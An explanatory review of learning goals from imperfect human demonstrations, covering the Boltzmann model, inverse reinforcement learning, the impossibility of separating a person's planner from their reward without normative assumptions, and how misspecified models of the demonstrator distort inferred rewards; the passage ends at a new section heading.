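# Imperfect human demonstrations: noise, bounded rationality and teaching intent in learning from human behaviour

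## Learning goals from what people do

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system (the learner) picks up a skill, or an estimate of what somebody wants, from records of people (the demonstrators) acting. Each record, or demonstration, is a sequence of situations with the action the person took in each. These methods are most appealing when the goal is hard to write down. Driving is the usual example. A competent driver can demonstrate how to drive without specifying exactly how the different things a driver cares about should trade off against each other, which may be difficult to do, as Abbeel and Ng observed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

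But people drive imperfectly, as they do everything else. A learner that infers goals from actions has to assume something about how the two relate, and a wrong assumption can lead it to the wrong goal. The most common assumption is that people usually do what is best for them and otherwise make random mistakes. The precise form of this assumption is the Boltzmann model.

### Situations, actions and values

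Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s (the situations that can arise), a set of actions a, and the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so where a left turn leads does not depend on how the driver reached the junction. A reward function R(s, a) measures how much the demonstrator values each action in each state. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Demonstrations are samples from the demonstrator's policy, and the learner does not observe the reward function.

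An action can be unpleasant and still be worth taking, which is why the theory needs one more quantity. The action value Q adds the reward of acting now to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

Suppose a driver can pay a toll, at a reward of −2, to reach a fast road worth 5, or pay nothing and join a slow road worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the toll route has a Q-value of −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 and the free route has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the driver pays the toll. A learner that inferred rewards directly from actions would wrongly conclude that the driver likes paying tolls. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of the driver's planner, which is the process, good or bad, that turns a person's reward function into a policy.

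### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which training reduces the difference between the policy's action and the person's in each situation, without using a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, and the learner then works out its own policy for that reward.

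The second method is more roundabout, but what it learns can apply where the expert gave no demonstration. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. A learner that has inferred that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. The reward also transfers to a robot with a different body. If the robot is slower or wider than the expert's car, the expert's actions may be wrong for it even though the expert's goal is right.

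Cloning also suffers from what the same textbook calls covariate shift. Small errors in the copied policy take the robot into situations slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors and drifts further from them. Even a perfect clone reproduces the person's mistakes, whereas IRL might recover what the person was trying to do.

Many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. One is always the function that gives zero reward everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterising the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. IRL algorithms differ largely in the extra criterion they use to choose from this set.

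### The Boltzmann model

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Taken literally, this assumption fails as soon as the person makes one mistake. If a commuter takes route A on Monday and route B on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, both choices can be optimal only if the two routes are worth exactly the same. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same problem in the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng. If the expert is suboptimal, there may be no reward under which the expert beats every alternative, and the optimisation can then return a useless all-zero answer.

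According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the field quickly moved from optimal demonstrators to "noisy-rational" ones, with several groups converging on one formula for different reasons. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the numbers into probabilities. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the probability of taking the best action approaches 1. A person who follows the formula is called Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution it uses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most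 current IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or follows causal entropy maximisation. This last model is closely related to the Boltzmann model and rewards the demonstrator for keeping behaviour random as well as for doing well.

Papers disagree about what goes in the exponent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a common version, in which Q is the optimal action value. This is a rather odd model of a person, because it assumes they know the exact long-run consequences of every action and make mistakes only when choosing. Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" value instead, which adds a bonus for randomness in later choices. In another version, the person chooses once, among entire trajectories, with probability proportional to exp(β × the trajectory's total reward). Ghosal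 and colleagues object that this makes little sense when outcomes depend partly on chance, because nobody can then choose in advance which trajectory will occur. In all of these versions, the better option is always more likely to be chosen.

### Where the formula comes from

The exponential form dates back to 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. If somebody picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may make them pick both less often but should not change the ratio. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that a slightly stronger version of this rule implies the exponential form. Suppose the odds of a over b depend only on the difference between their values, through some increasing function ψ. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over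 c, must equal the odds of a over c. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂) for any two differences, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. The argument needs a third option. Pitis notes that with only two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the rule, so the exponential is just a convenient choice.

Another derivation of the Boltzmann model starts from faulty perception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a person who perceives each option's hidden utility with some error and picks whichever option looks best at the time. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. Applied to pairs, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers of language models use to learn from people's comparisons of two answers.

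The Boltzmann formula entered IRL in two main ways. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), applied it to whole trajectories. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as kilometres of motorway or the number of stop signs. The learner records the average of each feature over the expert's trips and looks for a probability distribution over routes with the same averages. Many distributions fit, so the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which is as spread out as the averages allow and adds no other assumptions. If there are no chance events, this distribution gives each route a probability proportional to exp(weights × features), as in the Boltzmann formula, and the learner fits the weights to make the observed trips as likely as possible. Ziebart and colleagues developed the technique for real driving data, which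 they described as inherently noisy and imperfect.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir kept a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior belief about which rewards are plausible. For each candidate reward, it uses the Boltzmann formula to compute how likely the observed actions would be, then multiplies the prior by that likelihood. This handles the many-rewards problem because candidates that explain the behaviour equally well keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior.

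A third justification addresses human imperfection most directly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. It models this by assuming that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Nothing else is known about how the person chooses, so the learner should again take the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the Boltzmann distribution with exactly one value of β for each ε. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the loss from choosing uniformly at random, β is zero. For larger ε, β is negative, and the person picks worse options more often than better ones.

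Simon's satisficer takes an option that clears a threshold, and the choices of a person who took the first adequate option would not generally follow exponential probabilities. The derivation uses only the average shortfall and deliberately assumes nothing else. That makes it a sensible default for a learner that knows nothing else, but it is not evidence that people's errors are distributed this way. Pitis offers the axioms as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the model's practical and theoretical attractions but argues that accurately inferring people's preferences requires richer accounts of bounded rationality.

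Luce's rule is also known to give groups of similar options too much total probability, and the problem is worst with trajectories. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer about 9%, because the same answer is counted ten times. Paths through space always have this problem, since any path has endless near-copies a few millimetres away. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that Luce's axiom was meant for discrete, different options, and proposes a variant of the model that accounts for how similar each trajectory is to the others.

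### What choices can and cannot fix

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the exponent, β × Q, unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. Pitis concludes that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, and that any claim about the "right" β is meaningless until someone fixes that scale. A careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can therefore behave identically.

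Researchers often assume a value for β rather than estimate it. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work typically left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. This is harmless if the learner can scale the rewards freely to compensate, but it matters when the learner chooses among a fixed list of candidate rewards. Suppose the two candidates are "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", both equally plausible at first, and the person takes B once. A learner that assumes β = 1 then gives the second candidate a probability of 73%, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it more than 99%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.

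### Two routes to work

A commuter can take route A, which has a reward of 2 for her, or route B, which has a reward of 1. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she takes A with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Her average reward is then 1.73, so her shortfall, which Jeon and colleagues call ε, is 0.27.

A learner that also assumes β = 1 but does not know her rewards observes her for 100 mornings and sees her take A 73 times and B 27 times. It estimates the difference in value as the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), which is 0.99, very nearly the true difference of 1. It can recover only the difference, since routes worth 102 and 101 would produce the same choices. The 27 mornings on the worse route are useful because the learner can infer from their frequency that A is only moderately better. Chance still leaves a margin of error, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44,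 and more mornings would shrink it around the right answer.

Suppose the same commuter now wrongly believes that roadworks have made route A miserable, so she acts as if it were worth −1.2. Her goals haven't changed, and she would still prefer A if she knew the facts, but she takes B on 90% of mornings. The learner isn't given her false belief, so it computes ln(10/90) and infers that A is worth about 2.2 less than B, which is wrong in both size and sign.

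More data makes this worse. If the choices are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, so evidence accumulates quickly. After ten mornings, nine of them on B, the false hypothesis that B is better by 2.2 makes the record about 7,000 times as likely as the truth does. After twenty mornings with the same proportion on B, it makes the record about 50 million times as likely. The 95% interval is about −2.9 to −1.5 after 100 mornings and narrows to −2.26 to −2.13 after 10,000, so the learner becomes nearly certain of something false.

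Telling the learner that the commuter is less reliable than it had supposed does not help either. The record fixes the product of β and the difference at −2.2, so the learner would infer a difference of −22 if β were 0.1 and −0.22 if β were 10. No positive β makes the difference positive, but a negative β does. A commuter who prefers A by 1 and has a β of −2.2, and so systematically seeks out the worse route, produces the same record as one who prefers B by 2.2 and has a β of 1. The learner therefore cannot separate a person's goals from their errors using choices alone. It rejected the first explanation only because its model ruled out negative values of β beforehand.

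This problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the demonstrator and how the demonstrator behaves. The Boltzmann model allows for one kind of error, noise, which varies from one choice to the next. A commuter deep in conversation might miss the turning for route A one morning and end up on B, but take the right turning on another morning. Noise tends to average out, as it did over the first 100 mornings.

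Her false belief about the roadworks is a systematic bias, an error that recurs in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. People have many other biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. Psychologists and computer scientists have built models of some of them, which learners can use in place of the Boltzmann formula.

A model can misread a person's goals even when she makes no errors. Suppose a commuter is teaching a new colleague the way to work, so she takes a longer road past landmarks he will need to remember. On her usual drives she is a literal demonstrator, a person who simply performs the task. With the colleague in the car she is a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses actions to inform whoever is learning from them, even if those actions are less efficient. A model that treats the drive as an ordinary commute may infer that she likes the longer road,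 while one that knows she is teaching could learn more from that single trip than from a week of her usual driving.

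## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

The commuter who mostly took route B might have preferred B, or she might have preferred A and systematically picked the route she liked less. The same ambiguity affects every inference from behaviour to goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner that assumes nothing about how well a person plans can infer nothing about that person's reward function, however much behaviour it observes. The paper also argues that a preference for simple explanations, the usual solution to such problems, does not help.

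### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The planner, which contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits, maps the reward to the person's behaviour, the policy p(R). A pair is compatible with observed behaviour if p(R) is exactly that behaviour.

To set aside any shortage of data, they assume the learner already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have not yet come up. They also assume the person takes one fixed action in each state, though they note that the same setting can represent random-looking behaviour and behaviour that depends on the past.

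Suppose Maya buys a bag of sweets on her way home every weekday and walks past the same shop at weekends. She might like sweets after work and be good at getting what she likes. Or she might want to give up sugar but lack willpower when she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three stranger explanations, which they call degenerate, that anyone could construct for any behaviour.

One combines a perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what Maya does. Buying sweets on a weekday and walking past at the weekend are each worth 1, and the alternatives are worth 0. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces her behaviour.

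Another account reverses both the reward and the planner. Everything Maya does is worth −1 and the alternatives are worth 0, but her planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. On this account, she hates weekday sweets and buys them because she always chooses the worst option.

It is also possible that Maya wants nothing. Every action would then be worth 0 to her, and her planner would be a fixed habit that returns "buy on weekdays, walk past at weekends" for any reward function.

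All five explanations predict the same purchases, but they give very different advice to somebody who wants to help her:

| Planner | Reward | What would help Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Likes sweets after work | Keep her supplied on weekdays |
| Gives in when tired | Wants to give up sugar | Suggest a route that avoids the shop |
| Always takes the best action | 1 for whatever she does | Let her carry on exactly as she is |
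| Always takes the worst action | −1 for whatever she does | Stop her buying on weekdays and give her sweets at weekends |
| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |

The fixed habit also proves the general result that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Because the habit ignores the reward function, it can be paired with any reward function and still produce Maya's behaviour. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Behaviour can rule out a planner, but only if no reward function would lead that planner to produce the behaviour.

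### How large the loss can be

A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about systems that receive corrupted reward signals. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose a helper has to decide once whether to give Maya sweets. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. If the helper gives her sweets with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if she values sweets at −1 and going without at 1. If her values are reversed, it is 2(1 − q). At least one of these is 1 or more, whatever q is, so a helper that knows nothing about her reward can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin.

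The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound of one half. The bound also describes only the worst case, not how much a typical learner would lose. One referee for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and recommended emphasising simplicity instead.

### Why more environments do not help

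If the learner knows that a person plans well, watching them in several environments can reveal much more about what they want. A driver who pays a toll to reach a fast road might like fast roads or might like paying tolls. Watching the same driver in a second town, where the fast road is free and the slow road has a toll, would show which.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes an optimal agent. A small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant, unless the agent values everything equally. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly report that two environments are enough if actions have sufficiently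 different consequences in them.

These results no longer hold if the planner is unknown. The learner can treat all the towns as one large environment, in which each state includes the name of the town, and the earlier proof applies unchanged. The driver's fixed habit becomes a list of what he does in each town. The reversed explanation also still fits his behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with the reward −R behaves exactly like p with R in every town the driver could visit.

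Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from choices. They usually assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, but those beliefs may also be unknown. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the total number of unknowns in a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. With two kinds of day and two possible actions, as in Maya's case, it gives 11 unknowns, while her behaviour supplies only two numbers. They also show that, under the Boltzmann model, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability reproduces the behaviour exactly, even though this reward is wrong. It is much like rewarding Maya for whatever she does, and it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

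Knowing roughly how a person plans may not be enough either. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot identify the best policy for a person who discounts the future non-exponentially.

### Why simplicity does not help

Results like Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem are known as no-free-lunch theorems, and they are usually not very worrying. Without assumptions, no number of past sunrises is evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people get around this by preferring simple hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope that the same principle would rule out the hypothesis that Maya hates everything she does.

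Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because a program that prints them usually can't be much shorter than the list itself. A learner can build a preference for simplicity into its prior by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit its program needs.

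A program that describes a compatible pair needs only one extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to become a program for the person's policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. For the perfect planner, a few lines of code return a reward of 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and a short loop picks the action with the highest reward. The fixed habit needs only the policy and a reward of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most some number of bits, c, more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

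Reversing any pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed version is also about as simple as the original. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether Maya wants something or its opposite.

Provided that c is small, this proves that simplicity cannot favour the right explanation by more than c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity would count against it. By "right" they mean compatible with human judgements about what is rational. Nobody has a formal definition of that, so their case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

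Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic planner has to specify how large each bias is, not merely that it exists. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates a person's biases from their wishes needs many such details. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out, as what they acknowledge is weaker evidence, that people have thought about rationality for thousands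 of years without finding a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to goals.

If the conjecture holds and the right explanation needs just 20 more bits than a degenerate one, the degenerate explanation starts out about a million times as probable. Because both make identical predictions, no later observation can change that ratio.

The theorem's weak point is the choice of programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on it. The theorem would be false in a language where the single character "0" stood for Maya's true planner and reward. Translating between any two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where c is intuitively low enough. A NIPS referee who read a draft with a different proof asked for upper limits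 on the constant in that version. The published paper gives no numerical limit on c either. If c were 100 bits, the proof alone would not rule out simplicity favouring the right explanation by an enormous factor. But a minus sign or a loop takes very few lines in an ordinary language, and a language that made the right explanation especially short would already have the answer built into it.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise long running times, but these do not rule out the fixed habit, which runs about as fast as the behaviour. Penalising only a complex reward does not rule out the fixed habit either, because its reward is zero, and penalising only a complex planner does not rule out the planner that always takes the best action. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate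 pairs, but somebody could construct others that split the complexity more evenly.

Scientists can usually ignore the differences between theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory to build the same satellite. But a system that acts on a person's inferred preferences will act differently depending on which explanation of the person's behaviour it adopts. A commenter on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee and does not take heroin. Everything he does can fit the explanation that he would rather not drink coffee but does so out of weakness, or the explanation that he would be happy on heroin and is mistaken not to take it.

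### Normative assumptions

A learner therefore needs assumptions about the reward, the planner or both that observation cannot supply, such as which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. A probabilistic learner needs a prior over planners before it can work out how likely some behaviour is under a given reward.

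Requiring β to be positive in the Boltzmann model is a normative assumption, because it rules out the reversed Maya before the learner has seen her buy anything.

Looking inside a person's head would not remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if a variable called "probability of winning" represented that probability. It is harder still to say what a pattern of brain activity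 represents.

The same choice arises when somebody influences a person's behaviour. Suppose an advert gets Maya to buy sweets at weekends too. Perhaps she still acts rationally and now wants weekend sweets, in which case the advert did her no harm. Or perhaps her wishes haven't changed and the advert has overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann propose counting an influence as overriding someone's preferences if it leads them to act in ways that score badly under their own reward function. But a learner can only apply this test after deciding what Maya's reward function is.

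### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version because it removes the difficulties of gathering data and computing answers, but he thought it was still far from solved.

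Christiano's main point is that predictive accuracy, normally the sign of a better model, cannot show whether a model of human error is right. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better, the system needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and leave them out. The model of errors is therefore, in his words, "the main affair". He doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than modelling their behaviour completely.

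Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thought goal inference could work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He did not prove this judgement about difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why a complete table of a person's behaviour is not enough by itself, but it does not show how hard it is to find good assumptions to add.

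### What people already know about each other

People do seem to infer each other's goals successfully. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin probably values his health and a scorpion would threaten it. Similarly, if a man who hates anchovies picks up a tin of them, an observer can guess that he thought it was tuna.

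This is good evidence that goal inference can work in practice, but it does not contradict the theorem, because De Font-Reaulx's method makes a normative assumption about the planner, namely that people want what they believe are the means to their ends. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's goals, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Agreement does not prove that those assumptions are correct, but it suggests that a learner could use them instead of needing new ones.

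People also use more than the sequence of actions to infer what someone wants. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) asked people to infer goals in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Actions mattered most, but timing and whether a goal was solvable also influenced some judgements, especially when the actions were uninformative. A long pause might help an observer distinguish a considered choice from a careless one, but only if the observer assumes something about how pauses relate to thinking.

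Another reply is that some tasks have known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on what the players might believe, the researchers could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. A learner could similarly estimate a person's planner on tasks with known rewards and then use it on other tasks. This works only if the person wants what the task rewards, which may not be true of Alice, and makes similar mistakes on the other tasks. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but behaviour on the other tasks cannot confirm the second, because the rewards there are unknown.

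People can also say what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than demonstrating the wish by making it for several days. If Maya says she wishes she could stop buying sweets, that is strong evidence that she buys them because she lacks willpower.

Formally, though, speaking is another action, and Christiano's complete table already includes everything the person would say. If Maya always did the worst thing, she would also give the worst answer when asked. To learn from her words, the learner has to assume that she mostly knows what she wants and tries to say it. This assumption is not always true, although almost everyone would accept it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware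 of their own biases.

Each of these replies adds a normative assumption, and a fairly modest one may be enough for some purposes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assumed only that a person is improving, not that they already act well. In one version, the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, and in another, the person's behaviour approaches the Boltzmann model. They proved guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences and showed that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

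The theorem covers every conceivable planner, but any real learner considers only a limited set, so the theorem cannot show that a particular learner will fail. One of the NIPS referees also complained that the paper contained no experiments with people. The theorem does show that no amount of behavioural data can replace assumptions about how people plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that no realistic model of human behaviour can be free of all misspecification, so those assumptions will never be exactly right. Whether a learner can still be useful depends on how much error its inferences can tolerate.

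## How wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the inference fails

No model of a demonstrator is exactly right, so inferring rewards is only worthwhile if a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function. Theorists have reached different conclusions about when this holds. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have proved that a tiny error in some of the learner's assumptions can leave no guarantee that the inferred reward function is better than an unrelated one. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan have proved that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which reward functions the learner considers and how to measure a mistake.

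### What it means to be robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of the demonstrator as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The person behaves according to one such function, g, while the learner assumes another, f. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's work, the learner has enough data to know the person's whole policy, g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. It then looks for a reward function R′ that produces the same policy under its own model, so that f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is close enough to R*.

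To rule out awkward cases, the learner's model must also be able to produce whatever the person does, since otherwise no R′ exists, and it must give a close enough answer when it is exactly right.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R′ is close enough to R*. The weaker one requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The difference matters when the best option is unavailable. A learner that knows only that a commuter likes route A best will advise her well until A closes, but may then send her down C when she prefers B.

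### What the standard models tolerate

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard. It cannot meet the stronger standard even when its assumption is true, because a person who always takes route A does not show how she compares routes B and C.

The Boltzmann model is much more robust. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using it finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best action most often. The person's errors can otherwise follow any pattern. For example, a commuter might take A on 60% of mornings, B on 39% and C on 1%, although B and C are equally good. The learner will wrongly conclude that she prefers B to C, but it will correctly conclude that A is best. The condition is also necessary, so the guarantee doesn't cover the commuter who believed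 in imaginary roadworks and took the worse route on 90% of mornings.

By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. The true β may be any positive number and may depend on what the person wants, but it must be the same in every situation. A driver who is careful at busy junctions and careless on quiet roads violates this condition. The learner can still work out the driver's best route, but it may misjudge how the driver ranks the others.

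Similarly, the maximum-entropy model, in which the person values randomness as well as reward, meets the stronger standard only if the error is in the weight they put on randomness. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors it tolerates under the weaker standard.

The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models look alike, and both are standard in the field, but a learner that assumes one when the demonstrator follows the other can get the demonstrator's preferences backwards. Suppose a museum's left door leads to one room worth 1 to a visitor, and its right door leads to a choice of ten rooms worth 0 each. Under the maximum-entropy model with a weight of 1, having ten rooms to choose from adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the value of the right door, so the visitor goes right about 79% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model, with optimal action values in the exponent,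 would conclude that the rooms on the right are better by 1.3, when they are actually worse by 1.

### When a wrong β is harmless

A wrong β does little damage when the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies. This works only if any upper limit on the size of rewards is high enough to allow the rescaled reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. Their main theorems assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and that the learner knows the expert's temperature, which corresponds to 1/β. They report that if the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This error may arise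 because the learner can offset the wrong temperature by rescaling the reward it infers. It would then plan with as much randomness as the expert and fall short of the best policy by the same amount.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The learner also has to assume a discount factor and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, none of the three standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies. In 2023 they wrote that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to a nearly correct reward, but they left the question open.

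Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is less reassuring. It replaces the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions called STARC. To compute it, one removes everything from each reward function that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5 apart, which means that they are largely unrelated. A small STARC distance guarantees that a system optimising one reward function will not do badly by the other, relative to the range of possible outcomes, while a large distance means that it could.

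Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The theorem covers any model whose predictions stay the same when a bonus at one step is cancelled by a suitably discounted penalty at the next. All three standard models have this property, as should any model with ordinary exponential discounting.

For example, a commuter can drive straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and her choices imply that stopping is worth 2 more to her than driving straight. The learner assumes her discount factor is 0.9, but it is really 0.89. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives 2 for arriving at the café and 0 for leaving it. Another gives −358 for arriving and 400 for leaving. Leaving comes one step later, so the learner values it at 0.9 × 400 = 360, and the total is again 2. At her real discount factor, leaving is worth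 only 356, so the total is −2. The second reward function therefore fits her behaviour perfectly at the learner's discount factor, but at hers it favours skipping the café she likes.

A person who hates arriving at a café and loves leaving it even more is not very plausible, and the smaller the error in the discount factor, the more extreme her rewards have to be. With a true discount factor of 0.899, the same reversal would take a reward of 4,000 for leaving. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors because it sets no limit on how large the two cancelling rewards can be relative to everything else she cares about. Only this relative size matters, since dividing every reward by 1,000 would leave the reversal in place. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid the problem by considering fewer reward functions, but point out that this is not straightforward because the true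 reward function has to be among them.

### A slightly wrong map of the world

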